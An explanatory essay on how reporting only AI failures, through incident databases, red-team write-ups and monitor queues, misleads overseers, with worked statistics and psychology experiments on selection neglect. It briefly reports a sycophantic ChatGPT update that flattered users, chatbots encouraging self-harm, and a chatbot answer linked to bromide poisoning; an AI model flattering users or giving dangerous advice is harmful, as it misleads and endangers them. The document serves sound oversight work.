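# How failure-only reporting distorts overseers' beliefs about AI systems

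## How reports of AI failures reach overseers

Failure-only reporting means telling the people responsible for an AI system only about the cases in which it went wrong. These cases arrive as entries in incident databases, transcripts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and outputs flagged by an automated monitor. An *overseer* is anyone who must judge how an AI system behaves and act on that judgement, such as a safety lead, a regulator or an auditor. A *reviewer* has the narrower job of reading individual cases and labelling each one a failure or not. If four reviewers read 50 conversations each and forward only the bad ones to a safety lead, that overseer may never see an ordinary conversation.

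Suppose a regulator has fifty reports of a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, and her minister wants to know whether the chatbot is dangerous. If the reports are accurate, they show that the chatbot can give such advice. To estimate how often it does, she needs the *exposure*, or denominator, which is the number of opportunities for a failure. If the chatbot held 10,000 health conversations in the period and 100 of them contained dangerous advice, the exposure is 10,000 and the *base rate*, or prevalence, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Her fifty reports would then cover half of the failures. But the same fifty reports could have come from ten million conversations, and she couldn't tell the difference from the reports alone.

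Aviation safety statistics usually account for exposure, meaning how much flying took place. The AI Incident Database, a public collection modelled partly on aviation's records, cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths since 1970 "when normalized for passenger miles". Reports about AI seldom include exposure, because most come through a *failure-only pipeline*, a process that passes on cases believed to be failures and drops everything else. Different pipelines drop cases at different points, so a regulator has to know which one produced the reports she receives.

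### Incident databases

In 2024 a 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His doctors describe his paranoia, hallucinations and three-week admission in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025). The case had to pass five filters before it became *Incident 1166* in the AI Incident Database.

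Harm came first. Anyone who asked ChatGPT a similar question out of curiosity, or wanted bromide for cleaning, had no injury to report.

Then somebody had to notice the connection with an AI system, which easily might not have happened. The man at first told the doctors that he took no medications or supplements. They suspected bromide because his chloride reading was very high and did not fit the rest of his blood chemistry. He mentioned ChatGPT only as he improved. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw his conversation log. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. That makes the man's account plausible but does not establish what he read.

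Press coverage was the third filter. A medical journal published the case on August 5, 2025, and general outlets then covered it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025) added a response from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, whose spokesperson pointed to service terms that rule out use for diagnosis or treatment. The case was newsworthy because it involved a rare syndrome, a psychosis and a famous product. If bad advice from the same chatbot had caused only a week of stomach ache, neither the journal nor the newspapers would probably have reported it.

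Next, someone had to submit the coverage to the AI Incident Database. Its *About* page encourages people to send in doubtful cases, but submissions depend heavily on a few people. The database's leaderboard credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, while anonymous submitters come second with 156. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports Atherton's view that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that not all of that coverage reaches the database.

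Editing is the last filter. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five questions for a candidate:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause what happened?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Is the evidence adequate?

An incorrect chatbot answer that nobody relies on usually fails this test. The editors treat it as an "issue" (a potential harm) or as an ordinary product error. The bromide case passed, and five reports about it went into one incident record. If the regulator's fifty reports came from the database at that ratio, they would cover ten events. The record has the journal article's date because the exact date of admission is unknown, so the incident appears at least seven months late on a chart of incidents by month.

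All of this is consistent with the founder's aim. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) traces the project to late 2018 and to the example of aviation and nuclear power, industries that collect their failures to avoid repeating them. An engineer who wants to know what has gone wrong with medical chatbots needs a good description of the bromide case and has little use for a percentage.

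The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that no law obliged anyone to report AI failures, so the founders relied on cases notorious enough to appear in the popular or research press. Two researchers supplied the first links. An assistant drew keywords from them, searched Google, opened relevant results from the first three pages and left out material that was hypothetical, academic or without real harm. The maintainers therefore ask readers to treat the contents as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents in the industry. The current editors, Atherton and McGregor, expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. They also warn against using incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure.

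The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a larger, almost entirely automated collection that tracks incidents and hazards in real time as evidence for policymakers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. The monitor, known as AIM, takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and each event takes the most common label. Another model writes the summary and merges similar events. The OECD gives two figures for the daily output, around 10 and an average of 30, and accepts that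 the result is probably a subset of what happens worldwide.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, labelled an "automated media discourse monitor", does not need the harmed person to submit a report or a volunteer to find an article. It therefore has fewer human bottlenecks, but it depends even more heavily on the press. In December 2026 it held about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The newest entries included a speech by the head of MI6 about catastrophic AI risks and a cryptocurrency exchange's fund for stronger encryption. Both counted as hazards, and neither involved a system that had failed.

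AIM's entries are also hard to use for counting events. The OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) combines a fatal overdose in California, the poisoning of two men in South Korea and the planning of a shooting in Florida in a single entry. But news that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. Fifty AIM entries might therefore describe more or fewer than fifty events, and some might describe warnings. Researchers can check how far database counts differ from fuller records only where those records exist.

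### Red-team reports

Red-team testers start by deciding what to look for. Suppose a tester wants the chatbot to recommend a toxic substance as food. She writes 200 prompts, six of them work, and her report includes only the two most alarming transcripts. The reader sees two failures and none of the 194 refusals. Even the full tally of six in 200 would, alone, tell the reader little about how the chatbot answers ordinary users who ask what to have for dinner, because the tester wrote her prompts to cause the failure.

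OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document from 2023, describes these steps unusually openly. The company chose areas to test partly from risks already seen in language models and partly from fields where users were showing more interest. It first tested where it guessed the danger was highest, then adjusted over several rounds. More than 50 outside experts took part. OpenAI acknowledges that they leaned towards people with higher education or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced how they probed the model. The testing was unlikely to find a danger that none of them had thought of.

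OpenAI then chose which examples to publish. It describes them as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular harms, and cautions that one example cannot show the breadth of ways a problem may appear. Many of the examples compare an early version of GPT-4, which had minimal safety measures, with the version prepared for launch. One of the prompts asks for several ways to kill the most people with one dollar. A hurried reader could vividly remember an answer from the early version and attribute it to the product on sale.

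The company also ran quantitative tests, which measured how likely the model was to produce banned content when given prompts designed to elicit it. These tests were meant to compare versions of the model during training. They do have a denominator, but it includes only hostile prompts. Other figures of this kind, usually called attack success rates, have the same limitation.

Looking only for failures is reasonable for the people who commission red-teaming. OpenAI adopts a definition of red-teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and one working attack is enough to justify a repair. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, which covers a 2024 model, expert red-teaming is also exploratory. Testers discover new risks, and the company then turns those risks into structured measurements. Overseers are misled when they receive the exploratory transcripts without the measurements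 and read them as a representative sample of the chatbot's conversations.

### Flagged-output queues

A flagged-output queue is a list of outputs that an automated monitor or a user has marked for human review. It exists to stop harm while a system is running. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on newly identified risks and added these classifiers to its monitoring to better enforce its usage policies.

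In a simple version, the monitor scores every conversation from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break a rule. Conversations that score above a threshold, say 80, enter the queue, and nobody reads the rest. Because reviewers have limited hours, triage puts the cases that look worst at the top, and those at the bottom may wait indefinitely. A reviewer then reads the case and labels it. Confirmed failures lead to a block, a warning or a repair and go into the report to the overseer. Dismissed cases usually lead to no action and are left out of the report.

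Monitors might well have missed the bromide conversation at first. A question about what can replace chloride looks like chemistry homework, and the danger arose in a kitchen, which no monitor could observe. Monitors also flag harmless content. OpenAI's example is a love story that a classifier may mark as unsafe because its characters are queer.

Three measures describe how well a monitor sorts conversations. In the earlier example, the regulator's chatbot had 10,000 health conversations and 100 cases of dangerous advice. In this version, the monitor flags 200 conversations and the reviewers label all of them correctly.

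| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless | 150 | 9,750 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real failures that the monitor catches, here 50 of 100, or 50%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 50 of 200, or 25%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags, here 150 of 9,900, or about 1.5%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. This monitor wrongly flags few harmless conversations, but three quarters of the conversations it flags are false alarms because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. Recall and precision apply to human reviewers too. A reviewer who gets 20 real failures and catches 15 has a recall of 75%.

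Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose the company lowers it until the monitor flags 1,000 conversations, 90 of them dangerous. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 9%. Four reviewers who can read 50 conversations each will leave 800 unread, so a company with so few reviewers has a practical reason to keep the threshold high. If it later hires enough people to read all 1,000, the number of confirmed failures the overseer sees will rise from 50 to 90 even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

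Someone with the whole labeled queue can calculate the monitor's precision. Recall also depends on the 50 failures the monitor missed, and the false-positive rate depends on the number of harmless conversations, most of which never entered the queue. An overseer who receives only the 50 confirmed cases cannot calculate even precision.

Overseers outside an AI company usually see even less than those inside it. McGregor argues that firms are best placed to catalogue AI failures but have a strong reason not to, since a written record of harms could become evidence in a lawsuit. Many instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws in a model, without describing them as harms. Unless a company shares those records voluntarily or a law compels it to, the reports a regulator sees are more likely to come from newspapers than from the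 company's internal records.

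## What can and cannot be inferred from failures alone

The regulator with fifty reports of dangerous health advice may receive a hundred the following year, and her minister will want to know whether the chatbot has become twice as dangerous. The number of reports she should expect is the product of three factors:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate per use × chance that someone reports a failure

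Suppose the chatbot held 1,000,000 conversations in the first year and failed in 200 of them, a rate of 0.02%. If a quarter of the failures led to a report, the overseer should expect 50 reports. Each of the changes below would raise that number to 100.

| What changed | Conversations | Failure rate | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 25% | 50 |
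| Twice as much use | 2,000,000 | 0.02% | 25% | 100 |
| Twice the failure rate | 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 25% | 100 |
| Twice the chance of a report | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 50% | 100 |
| Four times the use, half the failure rate | 4,000,000 | 0.01% | 25% | 100 |

Only a higher failure rate makes a conversation with the chatbot riskier, and in the last row the risk has halved. Smaller changes can also combine to double the count, as happens when all three factors rise by 26%. If failures occur independently and 50 are expected, the actual count will usually fall between 36 and 64, so a change from 50 to 60 may be due to chance.

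The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's yearly AI survey (2026). Any of the three factors could explain this 55% rise. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate exposure from harm for one kind of failure. It estimates that US users sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, exposure tripled while the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

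Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12 over the same period. For the three factors to multiply to that sixfold rise, entries per failure must have grown about 3.6 times. These figures are rough because Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's published data to every chatbot, and because several of the 2025 entries describe safety tests or general warnings rather than single conversations. In their simulation, exposure grew while harm per conversation fell in 59% of runs, both grew in 10%, and the trend was too weak to classify in the remaining 32%. Still, someone who looked only at the database would have seen six times as many entries and might not have considered that the chatbots had improved.

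The chance that a problem is reported can change for reasons that have little to do with safety. The FDA, the US drug regulator, lists publicity and a product's time on the market among the things that influence whether people report a side effect. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after a 2001 warning drew attention to it. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* suggests that such increases may occur because doctors have learned what to look for rather than because there are more cases.

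The number of reported failures also depends on equipment. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires certain companies to report crashes that involve automated driving under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits to hear about them from owners.

The factors can also change together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that public attention to AI grows with its use, so the AI Incident Database may collect more reports per failure as exposure rises. But journalists may lose interest in individual incidents once AI becomes routine, and the proposal treats this growing underreporting as probably the stronger effect.

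A database that records only harm leaves out failures that hurt no one. Suppose the chatbot's developer adds a warning that persuades users to check with a pharmacist. Reports of poisoning will fall even if the chatbot gives the same bad advice as before. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure causes harm. To measure the probability of failure, an overseer needs test results with known error rates or logs of near misses, meaning failures that someone caught in time.

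### Floors without ceilings

Verified reports set a minimum for the number of failures. NASA's *Altitude Deviations* (2008) is a set of fifty reports from the agency's voluntary system for pilots and air traffic controllers. According to its caveat about statistics, if NASA received 881 reports of some event, at least 881 such events occurred. NASA gets several thousand reports of altitude deviations a year and does not know whether they cover more than half of all deviations or only a small fraction.

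A count of reported failures is a reliable minimum only if the reports are accurate and each failure is counted once. The FDA warns that its database of side effects contains many duplicates, that the reports are unverified, and that a report does not prove the drug caused the event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news monitor for chatbot failures involving self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases were left.

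Failure reports can establish a minimum failure rate but not a maximum. If 50 failures are verified in 1,000,000 conversations, the failure rate is at least 1 in 20,000, but it could still be 1 in 100. To set an upper limit, an overseer has to assume that people report at least a certain share of failures. The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning, called partial identification, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* applies it to incident databases. The range of possible answers widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

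Suppose version A of a chatbot produces 50 verified reports and version B produces 100, each from 1,000,000 conversations. If people reported at least 80% of failures, A had between 50 and 63 failures and B had between 100 and 125, so B is worse. If people may have reported as few as 25%, A had between 50 and 200 failures and B had between 100 and 400, so A could be worse. The regulator can be sure that B is worse only if it knows that people reported more than half of A's failures.

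### A million conversations and one monitor

With an automated monitor, the calculation must also include false alarms. In the same 1,000,000 conversations with 200 failures, a monitor with 60% recall would catch 120 failures and miss 80. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 999,800 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
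| Failures | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,800 | 999,800 |
| Total | 1,120 | 998,880 | 1,000,000 |

The simplest way to find the precision is to count. Of the 1,120 flagged conversations, 120 are failures, which is 10.7%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer from the rates alone:

P(failure given a flag) = P(flag given a failure) × P(failure) ÷ P(flag)

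Flags can come from failures or harmless conversations, so the chance of a flag is 0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.001 × 0.9998 = 0.00112. The precision is therefore 0.00012 ÷ 0.00112, or 10.7%.

The figure is so low because failures are rare. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a given conversation is a failure are 1 to 4,999. The monitor is 600 times as likely to flag a failure as a harmless conversation (60% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 600, to 600 to 4,999, or about 1 to 8. A flag is strong evidence of a failure, but the flagged conversation is still probably harmless.

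Better recall would do little about this. If the monitor caught every failure, precision would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold instead, to 0.01%, would raise precision to 55%. The original monitor would also reach 55% on a product where failures were ten times as common, so a vendor's precision figure from one product may not hold on another.

Even if every flagged conversation is labelled correctly, recall is still unknown. The same 120 confirmed failures could be 120 out of 200 (60% recall), 120 out of 1,200 (10% recall), or all the failures there were (100% recall). The queue would look practically identical in each case. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read a sample of the 998,880 conversations that the monitor did not flag.

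### Four ways to misjudge the system

This chatbot's true failure rate is one in 5,000, but people at the company could form very different impressions of it. A safety lead who receives only confirmed cases sees nothing but failures, while the reviewers see about one failure in every nine conversations they read. Anyone who treats what they see as typical will greatly overestimate the rate.

Brundage, Little and You (2024), in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, give a general formula. Something's share of what a person observes is proportional to how common it is multiplied by the chance of observing it. For the monitor's queue, the chance of observing a failure is 60% and the chance of observing a harmless conversation is 0.1%, so the formula gives the same 10.7% as Bayes' rule. In a failure-only pipeline, the chance of observing a harmless conversation is zero, so failures make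 up everything the overseer sees, whether the true rate is one in ten or one in a billion.

Writing about politics, Brundage and colleagues describe a "man bites dog" effect, in which journalists cover unusual events because they are unusual, making those events seem more common than they are. Someone who knows how likely each kind of event is to be reported can correct for this, but it would take experiments to find out whether people actually do.

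An overseer can also judge the rate too low, and careful overseers may be more prone to this. Suppose the safety lead looks up the traffic figures and divides her 120 confirmed failures by 1,000,000 conversations. Her result, 0.012%, leaves out the 80 failures that the monitor missed. Where reporting is voluntary, a much larger share of failures can go uncounted. In medicine, spontaneous reporting misses about 95% of adverse drug reactions, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, which would mean about a thousand reactions for every fifty reports.

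Poor information can make a company look safe. NHTSA notes that manufacturers of partly automated cars may not learn about a crash unless the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the automation was on. Similarly, a chatbot developer's queue could be empty because its monitor misses a type of failure it has never encountered. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts. They recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100.

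An overseer who knows the right failure rate may still have the wrong idea of what a typical failure looks like. Suppose 100 of the 200 failures are blatant, such as advice to drink bleach, and 100 are subtle, such as a dose that is slightly too high. The monitor catches 95 of the blatant failures and 25 of the subtle ones. Its overall recall is still 60%, but blatant failures make up 79% of the confirmed cases and only 6% of the missed ones. A team that repairs what it sees will spend most of its time on blatant failures. If it eliminates them all, the number of real failures in its queue will fall by 79%, but the total number of failures will fall by only half.

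Press coverage skews the picture in similar ways. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases built from news favour spectacular events and contain too few slow or widely spread harms. Coverage is also uneven. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found between 1 and 58 reports for each. Someone who browses the reports instead of the incidents will see the most covered incident 58 times as often as the least covered.

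Failures alone can also suggest a false cause. Suppose 140 of the 200 failures, or 70%, occurred in long conversations. Long conversations are riskier than others only if they make up less than 70% of traffic, so the safety lead would need to know their share of traffic before deciding whether to limit conversation length.

| Long conversations as a share of traffic | Failures per 10,000 long conversations | Failures per 10,000 short conversations | Risk in long conversations |
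|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 0.75 | 9.3 times as high |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | The same |
| 90% | 1.6 | 6 | About a quarter as high |

If long conversations account for 90% of traffic, short ones are riskier, and a limit on length could push users towards them. The table also assumes that the safety lead knows about all 200 failures. In practice she would know about only the 120 confirmed ones, and a monitor may do better on long conversations because they contain more text. If it caught 80% of the failures in long conversations and 38% of those in short ones, 84 of the 120 confirmed cases would be long, which is again 70%, even though the full 200 would be split 105 long to 95 short.

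Even good data on traffic would not prove that conversation length causes failures, because sicker people may write more and ask harder questions. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a link. If long conversations failed twice as often as short ones, that factor would have to make both long conversations and failures at least 3.4 times as likely.

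Looking only at failures can also hide a real cause. On January 27, 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, managers from NASA and Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, discussed whether cold weather damaged the O-rings, the seals in the boosters' joints. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the managers had compared launch temperatures only for flights with damaged seals. Those flights were spread between 53 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included, because heat had damaged seals on all four flights at 63 degrees or below but on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

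If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.3%. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But the managers could have found the pattern without new measurements, by including the records of flights on which nothing had gone wrong. Challenger launched in the cold the next morning and broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

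### What a single failure can establish

The shuttle engineers had also learned from individual failures. In June 1985 they took apart a joint from a flight launched that April. Their model predicted that hot gas would erode the main seal by at most 0.090 inches, as long as the seal closed properly. The erosion measured 0.171 inches, because the seal had never closed. That one joint was enough to refute the assumption that the main seal always worked, even without data on how often it failed. NASA's booster manager imposed a launch constraint, requiring a specific justification for each flight, and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

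If a developer claims that a chatbot never recommends a toxic substance as food, one verified transcript of it doing so refutes the claim. If the total number of conversations is known, verified failures can also refute weaker claims about how often failures occur. Fifty verified failures in 1,000,000 conversations are incompatible with a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, no matter how many others went unreported. But failure reports cannot confirm that a rate is low, even when no failures are reported.

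A failure can also reveal how things go wrong. In January 1985 the shuttle flew with its seals at 53 degrees, the coldest launch up to then, and hot gas got past the main seal in four of the boosters' joints. Thiokol responded with laboratory tests. At 100 degrees the seal material stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol had these results months before the Challenger launch. The tests, prompted by one bad flight, were arguably better evidence about the effect of cold on the seals than a comparison of 24 flights.

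NASA considers the narratives to be the real strength of its pilot reports. About 20 of the 50 altitude reports from 2008 concern departures from Teterboro airport in New Jersey, and many of those pilots describe the same mistake of climbing above 1,500 feet too early on one departure route. Four other reports describe a late change of runway or arrival route that removed altitude limits from the flight computer. Officials could use these accounts to redraw a chart or warn crews. But the reports do not show that Teterboro was more dangerous than other airports, because they do not include the number of departures, and NASA cautions that a problem may seem concentrated in one area simply because crews there are more willing to report it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly advises against using the reports to determine trends but considers them potentially very effective for identifying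 hazards.

Reports about AI often lack the detail needed to identify what caused a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two accidents that involved the same autonomous vehicle and caused similar harm. Unexpected braking triggered one, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. An engineer who knew only that two accidents had occurred could not tell that they required different repairs.

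Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that news reports seldom contain enough technical information for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. Since the AI Incident Database began seeking explanations from the companies responsible, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. A proper investigation can reveal much more. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk from the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Unusually, regulators had published detailed reports on the crash.

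### When a decision needs a rate

Some decisions can be made without knowing the failure rate because each failure would do so much damage. Suppose a safeguard costs 1,000 dollars per million conversations and prevents every failure. If each failure does 10,000 dollars of damage, the safeguard pays for itself at a rate of 1 in 10 million, so fifty verified failures in a million conversations are more than enough for the regulator to justify it. If each failure does only 10 dollars of damage, the break-even rate is 1 in 10,000. Her fifty reports show only that the rate is at least 1 in 20,000, which isn't enough to justify the safeguard. The true rate of 1 in 5,000 would justify it, but she can't learn that rate from the reports. For a failure that could kill many people, the break-even rate may be so low that one credible near miss is reason enough to stop.

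Withdrawing an AI system also has downsides that never appear in failure reports. A regulator who withdraws a health chatbot takes away its good advice too, and some people may turn to something worse. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must subtract any harm an AI system prevents by displacing other causes of harm. That calculation needs rates of harm for both the chatbot and whatever would replace it.

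A rate can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that proved sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users, and soon withdrew it. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the update had done well in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests had a proper denominator, but they measured signs of user approval, which flattery can increase.

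OpenAI explained this decision publicly because it had gone badly, so the example was itself selected for failure. Outsiders do not know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that number, the episode supports looking into testers' doubts before a launch, but not a rule that such doubts should always block one.

An overseer can use failures alone to correct a false claim, repair a fault that engineers can reproduce, add a case to a test suite, warn users or open an investigation. NHTSA uses its crash reports to decide where to investigate further, even though it has not adjusted the counts for miles driven. An overseer needs rates to say whether a system is becoming safer, which of two products is safer, whether a safeguard worked, or which kind of failure deserves most of a small team's time. The health regulator could issue a warning about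 sodium bromide immediately. Before telling her minister that the chatbot is more dangerous than last year, she would have to find out how many people used it and how many failures nobody reported.

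## Experiments on judging from selected cases and base rates

Suppose the health regulator learns how many people used the chatbot and roughly what share of failures people reported. She could still misread her fifty reports if she doesn't use those numbers. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether people use this kind of information.

Their work concerns two errors. *Selection neglect* means judging a population from a sample without allowing for how the sample was chosen. The regulator would make this error if she assumed her reports were representative of the chatbot's behavior. *Base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a single case. A reviewer makes this error by assuming that a flagged conversation is probably a failure just because the monitor is usually right.

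Selection neglect is hard to prove outside a laboratory. Brundage and colleagues imagine a voter who hears only good news about a party and comes to like it more. She may have ignored the news source's bias, or she may have allowed for it but underestimated it. An experimenter can rule out the second explanation by telling participants exactly which cases stay hidden. The participants in the selection experiments below were mostly students, online volunteers and police officers, and none judged an AI system.

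### Numbers that participants never saw

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants each saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule, had to answer questions about it correctly before starting, and could earn more for a more accurate final estimate.

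In one task the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Someone who saw a 150 and guessed "above 100" would next see 110, 150 and 110. Her four visible numbers average 130. But two numbers are missing, and under the rule both must be below 100, so each is 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. The best estimate is therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110.

The 74 people who did the task this way gave answers averaging 119, nearly halfway between the correct 110 and the 130 they would have got from the visible numbers alone. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a "70" in place of each hidden one. They had no more information than the others, but their answers averaged 110.

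Enke put all eight tasks on one scale, where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Hiding the other numbers moved answers up this scale by 0.4 to 0.6. It also lowered participants' expected earnings from the estimates to 6.33 euros, compared with 10.32 euros in the control group.

These averages combine people who reasoned differently. Enke sorted 224 participants, from three versions of the experiment with hidden numbers, by the rule that fitted the most of each person's answers. About a third were approximately correct. Another 51 (23%) used the visible average almost exactly. Most of the others followed no stable rule, though their answers also leaned towards the visible numbers.

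The arithmetic was not the main obstacle. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above 100, or only from below it, almost 80% of participants answered correctly. In another version, 75 people estimated the average of eight numbers after seeing four that the computer had picked at random. Because this sample was unbiased, they only needed to remember that the four hidden numbers would average about 100. Participants still neglected them as often as before. Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers do not come to mind.

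Several changes to the task were meant to test that explanation or to see whether people could learn.

| Change to the task | Participants | Effect on neglect |
|---|---|---|
| A hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown | 72 | Median fell from 0.50 to 0.10, mean from 0.50 to 0.30 |
| Only two possible values, 70 and 130, instead of a more awkward set | 75 | Fell by about 0.3 |
| Two numbers to average instead of six | 75 | Fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 |
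| One estimate at a time instead of two | 75 | Little change in the mean (0.42 against 0.49) |
| Six practice tasks, with the true answers afterwards | 75 | No reduction |

The hint, a single line in the instructions and on the screen, removed roughly half of the neglect. Feedback did not reduce it. Participants who learned the true average after each practice round could see that they had been wrong, but apparently not why. In an earlier series of similar experiments, Enke also showed people the differing estimates of others who had received the same information, and most kept their own. Similarly, a safety lead who learns that last quarter's estimate was too high may not understand why unless someone also tells her which cases she never saw.

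### Knowing how the cases were chosen

*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) used a task that more closely resembles a failure-only pipeline. Each participant, a student at the University of Valencia, had a virtual urn of 100 balls. Either 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest were blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It showed every red ball it drew, but each blue ball had only a 10% chance of being shown. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn held and said how confident they were.

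If the red balls represent failures, this computer reports every failure and very few ordinary cases. For an urn with 10 red balls and 90 blue ones, it would show every red draw but only a tenth of the blue draws, so about 53% of the balls displayed over many rounds would be red. Someone who took the display at face value would guess that the urn held 60 red balls.

Three groups of 62 students played the same game with different instructions.

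| What the students knew | Share of guesses that were 60 | Average guess, round 1 | Average guess, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31% | 42.1 | 36.6 |
| Some draws were hidden, but not which | 53% | 40.6 | 51.0 |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 57% | 45.6 | 49.8 |

Unbiased guesses would have been 60 about a third of the time and averaged about 37. Students who knew the exact rule came very close to both figures. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden did not do significantly better than those who had no warning, and their guesses became more inflated as they saw more data.

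Confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups and was about equally high in each. So the vague instructions neither caused nor limited the rise. By the later rounds many students had seen almost nothing but red balls, which should have made them suspicious, because they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Having studied statistics made no systematic difference.

Even with the exact rule, only 57% of guesses were the best available. The rest were errors, but they didn't raise the average guess.

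Enke's participants also knew the exact rule, and many of them still ignored the hidden numbers. The most likely reason is that their correction was much harder than the one in Valencia. A student in Valencia who knew that the computer had drawn five balls and displayed every red one could count the red balls and divide by five, without using the blue balls or the 10% figure. In Bonn, participants had to notice how many numbers were missing, work out which side the missing numbers were on, estimate their average and combine it with the visible numbers, usually for two sets at once. Median neglect fell to zero in Enke's simpler versions, which supports this explanation. López-Pérez and colleagues also suspect that complexity matters, but they kept it constant and left its interaction with the clarity of the rule to later research.

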